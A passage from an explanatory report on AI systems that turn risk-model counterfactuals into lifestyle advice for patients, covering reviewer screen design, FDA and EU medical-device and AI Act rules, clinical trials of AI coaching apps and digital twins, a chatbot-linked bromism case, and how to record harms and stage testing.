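| Medicines and illnesses | No heart medicine recorded; list last confirmed eight months ago. Patient reported knee pain yesterday. |
| Evidence for the intervention | One trial of coaching to walk more, 4,000 people: 56 cases per 100 instead of 59 over ten years. |
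| Uncertainty | Between 0 and 6 fewer cases per 100. Of 100 retrained models, 20 do not label this patient high-risk. |
| Message | The exact words that the patient will receive |

The screen should show the original values because a target can look fine without them. In Lenatti and colleagues' survey, clinicians accepted a lower target for "good" cholesterol even though they could see the original value, so the screen should also mark any change in a harmful direction. It should show "not recorded" where information is missing.

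The order in which reviewers see information also matters. A clinic could show them the patient's record first and ask what they would advise, or at least avoid, before revealing the draft. This takes time, so the clinic might do it only for selected cases. It could also slip a few messages with known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop. That would replace the 65% in the invented clinic with a measured figure.

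### American law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. Whether it is depends largely on its intended use. Congress has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. It has also excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, if the software meets four conditions:

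1. It does not analyse medical images or signals. The FDA counts a series of continuous glucose readings as such a signal.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

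The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. An agent that advises patients directly fails the third condition. One that drafts advice for a physician might pass if it shows the kind of information in the table above. A program like GlyTwin, which starts from continuous glucose readings, would probably fail the first condition whether a patient or a physician reads its output.

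The revision also relaxed the FDA's earlier position that software should offer a list of options rather than one recommendation. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the other conditions hold. Exercise advice would rarely qualify for this exception, because it usually has more than one appropriate answer.

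The fourth condition concerns whether a professional can review the basis for the advice. The experiments show that many professionals accept a wrong answer even when they can review its basis. A product may therefore satisfy the law even if its reviewers miss a third of its errors.

A second guidance document, *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, also revised in January 2026, covers products that pose little risk to users and stay close to lifestyle advice. These products can make claims about general health, such as better sleep or fitness. They can also claim that a healthy habit may help reduce the risk of a chronic disease, or help someone live well with it, if the link between the habit and the disease is well established.

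Calling a product "wellness" doesn't by itself keep it from being regulated as a medical device. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, because it considered the band's blood-pressure estimates a medical device function despite the company's wellness label. Within six months, the 2026 guidance allowed some blood-pressure estimates in wellness products under certain conditions.

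### European law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied to new devices since May 26, 2021. Transitional rules allow older devices to stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, but these rules don't cover a new health agent. The regulation defines a medical device by the purpose the manufacturer gives it, and the listed purposes include the prevention, prediction and treatment of disease. Software for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device.

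Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is placed in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. It goes into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above before it is sold. The European Commission proposed easing these rules in December 2025, partly because they put so much software into the higher classes.

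The EU's AI Act adds further duties in stages. Since August 2, 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The heavier duties are for "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices with AI that a notified body must assess. For these devices, the duties do not yet apply in December 2026. They start on August 2, 2027 under the Act's 2024 text, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

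One of these duties is directly relevant to the experiments with clinicians. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override them and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. An "approve" button would do little to meet this requirement.

### One product under two descriptions

Suppose a company sells the invented patient an app with a risk model, a counterfactual generator and a language model. The company first describes the app as wellness coaching, and later as a way to reduce the risk of heart disease.

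| What the company says and shows | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| "Build healthier habits." The app shows step goals and no disease risk. | Not a device, or a low-risk wellness product | Lifestyle software, so not a medical device |
| "Walking more, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help reduce the risk of heart disease." | Probably still within the wellness policy | Uncertain, because preventing disease is a medical purpose |
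| "Your risk of heart disease is 59%. Walk 3,000 more steps a day to lower it to 48%." | Probably a device, because it predicts disease in one person and advises that person directly | Probably a medical device of class IIa or higher, and therefore a high-risk AI system once those duties apply |

The middle row shows that "disease-risk reduction" covers two different claims in American law, a general statement about a habit and a calculation about a person. These classifications are interpretations of the rules, and a regulator could disagree with any of them after examining the product.

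The advice in all three rows may be identical, and so may the danger to a patient with angina. Xie and colleagues make the related point that the same function can carry different levels of risk for different patients. A company that chooses the first description avoids most of the duties but still needs the safety checks. It can also keep its warnings and stay within the wellness policy, since the FDA's 2026 guidance lets a wellness product suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading, provided it doesn't name a disease or recommend treatment.

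A language model makes it hard for the company to keep to its chosen description. The company may advertise healthier habits, but if a user asks whether walking will prevent a heart attack, the agent may reply with a personal risk and a target. The product is then doing what the third row describes, and a regulator could treat such replies as evidence of its real purpose. Before launch, the company can test the agent with several hundred such questions. If the app is supposed to be only a coach, the company can also withhold the risk score from the language model.

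## Clinical trials, deployed assistants and reports of harm

Only a trial can show whether people who use a health app become healthier, however the company describes the app to regulators. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had patients follow advice that a language model wrote from counterfactuals and then measured what happened to them. Nobody has followed the coaching plans of Lee and colleagues, who present their work as preparation for a prospective study, or the meal and insulin proposals from GlyTwin.

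Researchers have tested language-model advice and counterfactual search separately, in very small trials. In one, people followed a language model's advice that involved no counterfactuals. In the other, a program searched for changes that would improve a prediction, but no language model wrote the advice.

The review *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes a pilot in Thailand by Philuek and colleagues. Six healthy, overweight male students followed an exercise programme written by ChatGPT-4.0, and three others served as controls. After eight weeks, the six had a significantly lower BMI. Healthy students are among the people least likely to be hurt by an exercise plan, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about safety for someone at high risk of heart disease.

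### Daily texts from a search program

The second trial comes closest so far to testing counterfactual advice. In *Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care*, Wang, Faruqui and colleagues (2026) sent daily text messages to people with type 2 diabetes. A "digital twin" is a model that predicts how a particular patient's body would respond to a change, but this one was fitted to groups of patients with the same diet and conditions.

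The system worked in four steps:

1. A neural network predicted the next day's glucose and weight from food, steps and the previous day's measurements.
2. A search program looked for amounts of carbohydrate, fat, fibre, protein and activity that would improve the prediction.
3. Another program turned the amounts into a meal plan.
4. A nurse checked the plan and chose a motivational message from a prepared list before the text went out.

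The search minimised

$$\sum_i \lambda_1 m_1\hat{G}_i+\lambda_2 m_2\hat{W}_i+\lambda_3 m_3(1.5-K_i)$$

where $\hat{G}$ is predicted glucose, $\hat{W}$ is predicted weight and $K$ is the ratio of fat to other nutrients, which matters for people on a ketogenic diet. Each $\lambda$ is meant to be 0 when its target is met and 1 otherwise. Each $m$ is a penalty from 1 to 1,000 that the nurse could raise for unsuitable proposals.

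The glucose term is zero while predicted glucose stays between 70 and 130, but outside that range the program adds the predicted value to the total. A dangerously low prediction of 50 therefore scores better than 65 or 135. If the program found no option within the range, the formula as printed would rank the most dangerous of these three first, though the nurse could reject the proposal.

Of the nineteen participants, ten received the texts for three months and nine continued with their diet and self-monitoring. The first group lost an average of 5.87 pounds (2.7 kilograms) and the second 3.57 pounds (1.6 kilograms). The abstract describes the first group's loss as significantly greater, with p < 0.012. In the results section, however, that figure refers to the group's own weight loss, and the control group's loss has a p-value of 0.013. These two results don't establish a significant difference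 between the groups, and the paper reports no separate test of that difference.

Participant selection is another problem. Wang and colleagues included only people with complete records from both halves of the study, but nobody could have known at the start of the second half whose records would be complete. If they dropped people afterwards for missing data, those who found the advice unhelpful or unpleasant may have been more likely to be excluded.

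The paper gives no count of adverse events. It reports that average glucose didn't change significantly, but an average can stay level while one person has several dangerous lows. Even if none of the ten participants had come to harm, the true rate of harm could plausibly have been as high as 26%. The researchers acknowledge that the trial can't separate the effect of personalised advice from the effect of a daily text.

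### An app compared with human coaches

The best-known trial of automated lifestyle advice is much larger. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 American adults with prediabetes to either an app called Sweetch or a remote programme led by human coaches. Prediabetes means blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes.

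A participant counted as a success after 12 months if they had kept HbA1c below 6.5% and done at least one of three things: lost 5% of their weight, lost 4% and exercised for 150 minutes a week, or lowered HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. In the app group, 58 of 183 people succeeded (31.7%), compared with 59 of 185 in the coached group (31.9%). The researchers had decided beforehand to call the app "noninferior" if they could rule out a success rate more than 15 percentage points lower than the coached group's. They could rule out a rate more than 8.2 points lower, so the app met this criterion.

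The trial is good evidence that referral to the app did about as well as referral to a coach. It is weaker evidence that the app prevents diabetes, because nobody in the trial went without a programme, and some people's HbA1c would fall by 0.2 points through ordinary variation between tests. The case for a benefit therefore relies on older research, in which adults who completed a human-led programme were 58% less likely to develop type 2 diabetes (cited in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People*, 2025).

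*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that more people started with the app than with a coach (93.4% and 82.7%) and more completed the program (63.9% and 50.3%), but no more of them succeeded. Slightly fewer lost 5% of their weight (16.9% with the app and 20.0% with a coach). Completion rates, which companies can easily advertise, did not predict better results here.

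The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial. The human-led programmes and the maker of Sweetch were paid for their services but did not analyse the data. The trial's abstract gives no figures for adverse events. Halsey (2025), in *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching in Landmark Trial*, lists other limitations, including that participants knew which programme they were in and were motivated volunteers who were already quite active.

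Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) explain in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* that the Sweetch app adjusts its phone notifications by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards or penalises a program according to the results of its choices. The reward depends on what the user does, so the app learns which prompts get someone to walk. It doesn't use counterfactuals or estimate how much that walk would lower the person's risk. The trial excluded people with severe cardiovascular conditions and those taking drugs that strongly affect weight or glucose, who are among those most likely to be harmed by a bad target.

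Lalani and colleagues found that the odds of success were 2.6 times as high for people who opened the app on the most days as for those who opened it on the fewest. But people who are losing weight may open the app because they enjoy seeing the result, so advice to open it more often might not help anyone.

### Blood pressure falls with and without coaching

An automated program for high blood pressure comes closer to a counterfactual. Leitner, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of an AI-Based, Autonomous, Digital Health Intervention*, gave people a blood-pressure monitor and used their activity trackers and daily questionnaires to train a separate model for each person. The program found the habit most strongly associated with that person's blood pressure, such as sleep or salt, and sent a recommendation about it every week. It could send only 37 recommendations, which physicians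 had helped write.

Average systolic blood pressure fell by 8.1 mm Hg over 24 weeks, and by 14.2 mm Hg in people who started at 140/90 or higher. The study had no control group, so these results are less impressive than they would be in a randomised trial.

Much of the fall in blood pressure could have happened without the coaching. The researchers recruited people whose latest clinic reading was at least 140 systolic or 90 diastolic, and unusually high readings tend to be followed by lower ones. Only 55 of the 141 participants were still in that range during the first week, before the coaching could have had much effect. Most participants also took blood-pressure medication, and some may have started it shortly before the study. By 24 weeks, 39 people had left the study.

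Randomised trials show smaller effects. The review that describes the Thai pilot also reports a trial by Persell and colleagues, who assigned 333 adults with uncontrolled hypertension to an AI coaching app or a simple tracking app, with home monitoring. After six months, systolic pressure was 2.0 mm Hg lower with the coaching app, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.9 lower to 0.8 higher. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of digital interventions targeting lifestyle factors* pooled 12 randomised trials of digital programmes, with and without AI, and found an average advantage of 2.9 mm Hg. A fall of 5 mm Hg lowers the risk of major cardiovascular events by about 10%, according to research that Leitner and colleagues cite, so even a fall of 2.9 would be worthwhile, though it is only about a third of what the study without a control group might lead a patient to expect.

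Leitner and colleagues tracked one measure of safety. Two critically high or low readings in a row triggered a message to clinicians, which happened for 6 of the 102 people who stayed for 24 weeks. The study didn't establish whether the advice caused any of these readings, and it didn't count injuries from exercise. An endowed chair supported the work, and three of the four authors founded a company that licenses the technology.

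Leitner's personal models learned only associations, so the program may recommend changing a habit that has no effect on blood pressure. Chukwu and colleagues point out that a recommendation needs stronger assumptions than an explanation, including that an action would have the same result now as in the past. A fixed list of sensible actions limits the harm when that assumption fails, because actions such as sleeping better are rarely dangerous.

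### Digital twins for diabetes

Cleveland Clinic's *Randomized Clinical Trial Demonstrates AI-Supported Coaching Program Improved Outcomes* describes a trial of Twin Precision Treatment, a commercial programme from Twin Health. Researchers assigned 100 people with type 2 diabetes to the programme and 50 to usual care. After a year, 71% of the programme group had an HbA1c below 6.5% without any glucose-lowering drug except metformin, compared with 2.4% of the usual-care group.

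The outcome combines lower blood sugar with fewer drugs. A usual-care patient who reached 6.4% with the help of an extra drug would count as a failure despite having well-controlled blood sugar, so the 71% and 2.4% don't measure how many people had good control. The 2.4% also can't be a simple share of 50 people, since one person would be 2% and two would be 4%. It fits one person out of 41 or 42, so the analysis probably left out some of the usual-care group.

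The programme also includes much more than advice from software. Becker's Hospital Review's *Using AI to manage diabetes improves outcomes* mentions wearable devices and coaching by telephone or video. It reports average weight loss of 8.6% with the programme and 4.6% without. A copy of the trial's registration, in BiotechHunter's *Randomized Controlled Trial of Digital Twin Precision Treatment*, lists live coaching on nutrition, exercise, sleep and breathing, and names Cleveland Clinic as lead sponsor and Twin Health as a collaborator. These accounts of the trial give no adverse-event rates, which would be important in a programme that takes people off medication.

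Human coaches and frequent contact could explain much of the benefit. *From Architecture to Outcomes*, a review of digital twins for diabetes, notes that most studies compare the twins with standard care and calls for comparisons with other intensive programmes. A trial that gave both groups the same coaches but gave only one group the twin's predictions would show what the predictions add.

In another trial, people with type 1 diabetes could explore counterfactuals themselves. UVA School of Medicine's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026) describes patients using a digital twin to ask "what if?" without physical risk. Their time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 72% to 77%, or about 72 more minutes a day, and their HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. The study was a randomised trial, according to *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, but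 these are before-and-after figures. The programme also adjusted each patient's insulin settings every two weeks, so the "what if?" questions may account for only part of the improvement.

*Forecasting accuracy is not enough* argues that a twin should pass tests of physiological plausibility before anyone uses it this way. People usually take insulin when they eat, so in ordinary records glucose often rises after a dose. A neural network could forecast that rise accurately and still tell a patient who asks about an extra unit that more insulin means higher glucose. A patient who believed that answer might take too little insulin.

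### Health assistants already in public use

Companies have released health assistants without waiting for trials like these. Xie and colleagues cite Fitbit's health coach, which runs on Google's Gemini and entered public preview in October 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which began rolling out in January 2026. Such products can combine what a user types with wearable data and medical records.

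Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether ChatGPT Health recommends care urgently enough. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 answers. In 52% of answers about emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but sometimes recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the recommendation was more likely to change, usually to less urgent care.

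The 52% figure is not a rate for real users, who don't supply finished cases as the researchers did. It also depends on far fewer situations than the number of answers suggests, because each case appeared in 16 versions. The figure describes ChatGPT Health in early 2026, soon after its launch, and OpenAI has released newer models since then. The later test of GPT-5.5 on breathing problems covered general-purpose models, so it doesn't provide an updated figure for ChatGPT Health.

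For a counterfactual agent, this kind of error matters most when the patient reports a problem with the plan. If the invented patient writes that walking leaves them short of breath, an agent could treat this as a preference, keep steps at 4,000 and search for another counterfactual, even though the patient might need to see a doctor that day.

### A man who replaced his table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a well-documented injury involving an ordinary chatbot. A 60-year-old man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

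The man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water he was offered, and within a day he had hallucinations and tried to leave. The hospital held him for psychiatric treatment. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal range of 0.9 to 7.3. Bromide builds up in the body and affects the nervous system. Poisoning was fairly common a century ago, when many sedatives contained bromide. He recovered with fluids and an antipsychotic drug and went home after three weeks.

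The physicians never saw the patient's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide. It also included a statement that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The answer was right for some uses, since bromide can be a reasonable substitute in some cleaning products.

Sodium bromide contains no chloride, so it met the man's goal, but his question hadn't mentioned that the substitute had to be safe to eat, and it wasn't. A counterfactual generator can make the same kind of mistake, as IMPACT did with its insulin values.

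His chloride reading was falsely high because common laboratory methods can count bromide as chloride. An agent that tracked chloride as a feature would have recorded a rise and might have recommended cutting out even more salt.

Unlike an agent's counterfactual advice, the case involved no risk model, generator or predicted benefit, and the man chose the goal himself. The chatbot was old, and a current model might well ask about his purpose or warn him. Nobody can tell how far the reply influenced him, because the original conversation is missing. The case shows that someone can act on an unsafe substitution for months, but not how often counterfactual advice would lead to one.

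### What a report of harm would need to include

Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of people harmed and the number who received similar advice. The bromide report describes one injured person but does not give the number of people who asked about replacing chloride, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate.

Published cases are also an unusual sample. Doctors write up bromide poisoning because it is rare and has a clear test. If the invented patient gets chest pain while trying to reach a step target, hospital staff will probably record heart disease and never ask about an app. Some people at high risk would have had chest pain that week without any advice, so even with a complete list of such cases, researchers would need to compare app users with similar people who didn't use the app.

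Xie and colleagues suggest tracking reports of adverse events that involve AI, and checking whether they identify the model, platform, time and data sources. Reports about a counterfactual agent need to record more, because the error could have occurred at any step.

| What to record | What it would help investigators establish |
|---|---|
| Versions of the risk model, generator and language model | Whether other patients received advice from the same software |
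| The patient's original values, with dates and sources | Whether the advice started from wrong or old data |
| The counterfactual and the exact message | Whether the target was unsafe or the language model changed it |
| Medicines, illnesses and symptoms known at the time | Whether the agent missed a warning or never had the information |
| What the patient did, what happened and when | Whether the advice could have caused the injury |
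| How many people received similar advice, and for how long | How often the injury occurs among users |

The system can save most of this automatically, but only the patient or a clinician can report what the patient did. A clinic could ask about health apps when someone arrives with an unexplained injury or an odd blood test result. It should also record near misses, such as a patient who asks a pharmacist about a new supplement and learns in time that it would interact with their medicine.

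### Five stages of testing

Developers can look for many of these problems before an app reaches the public. Each stage of clinical testing answers a different question.

| Stage | Question | What happens to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Do the proposals make sense on stored records? | Nothing |
| Silent running | Does the system work with current patients and live data? | The agent writes messages, but no patient receives them |
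| Supervised pilot | Can patients understand and follow the advice, and what goes wrong when they do? | A small group receives messages that clinicians have approved |
| Randomised trial | Does the advice improve health compared with an alternative? | Chance decides who receives it |
| Monitoring after release | Does the benefit last, and are there rare or delayed harms? | Ordinary users receive it |

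Most work on counterfactual health advice is still at the first stage. Silent running would expose these systems to the problems of daily use, such as a tracker left in a drawer or an outdated medicine list. It would also let clinicians read enough messages to find uncommon errors. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages are unsafe, they would have to read about 3,000 and find none unsafe.

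Silent running can't show what happens once people act on the advice. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* warns that a small bias can look acceptable while treatment continues as before, then lead to unsafe decisions when the treatment changes. The supervised pilot is the first chance to catch such a bias, so it should include, under close supervision, some older patients and people who take several medicines. If the pilot included only healthy volunteers, the hardest cases wouldn't be tested until after release.

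The randomised trial needs at least three groups: usual care, advice from the language model without counterfactuals, and advice from the same model with them. If both kinds of advice do equally well, the counterfactuals do not improve the outcome, even if patients like them. Judging by the confidence interval in Persell's trial, comparing two groups would take about 1,200 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 mm Hg in systolic pressure. Detecting a difference in heart attacks would take many more people and several years, so developers will be tempted to measure only blood pressure or step counts.

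Software also changes faster than trials can run. During the Sweetch trial, the manufacturer could update the app and added features, including a new way to log meals. Such updates are realistic, but they make it harder to tell which version the result applies to. A developer should therefore decide before release which changes require new tests. A clearer font wouldn't require any, but a new language model should at least go back to silent running, because it may turn the same counterfactual into different advice.
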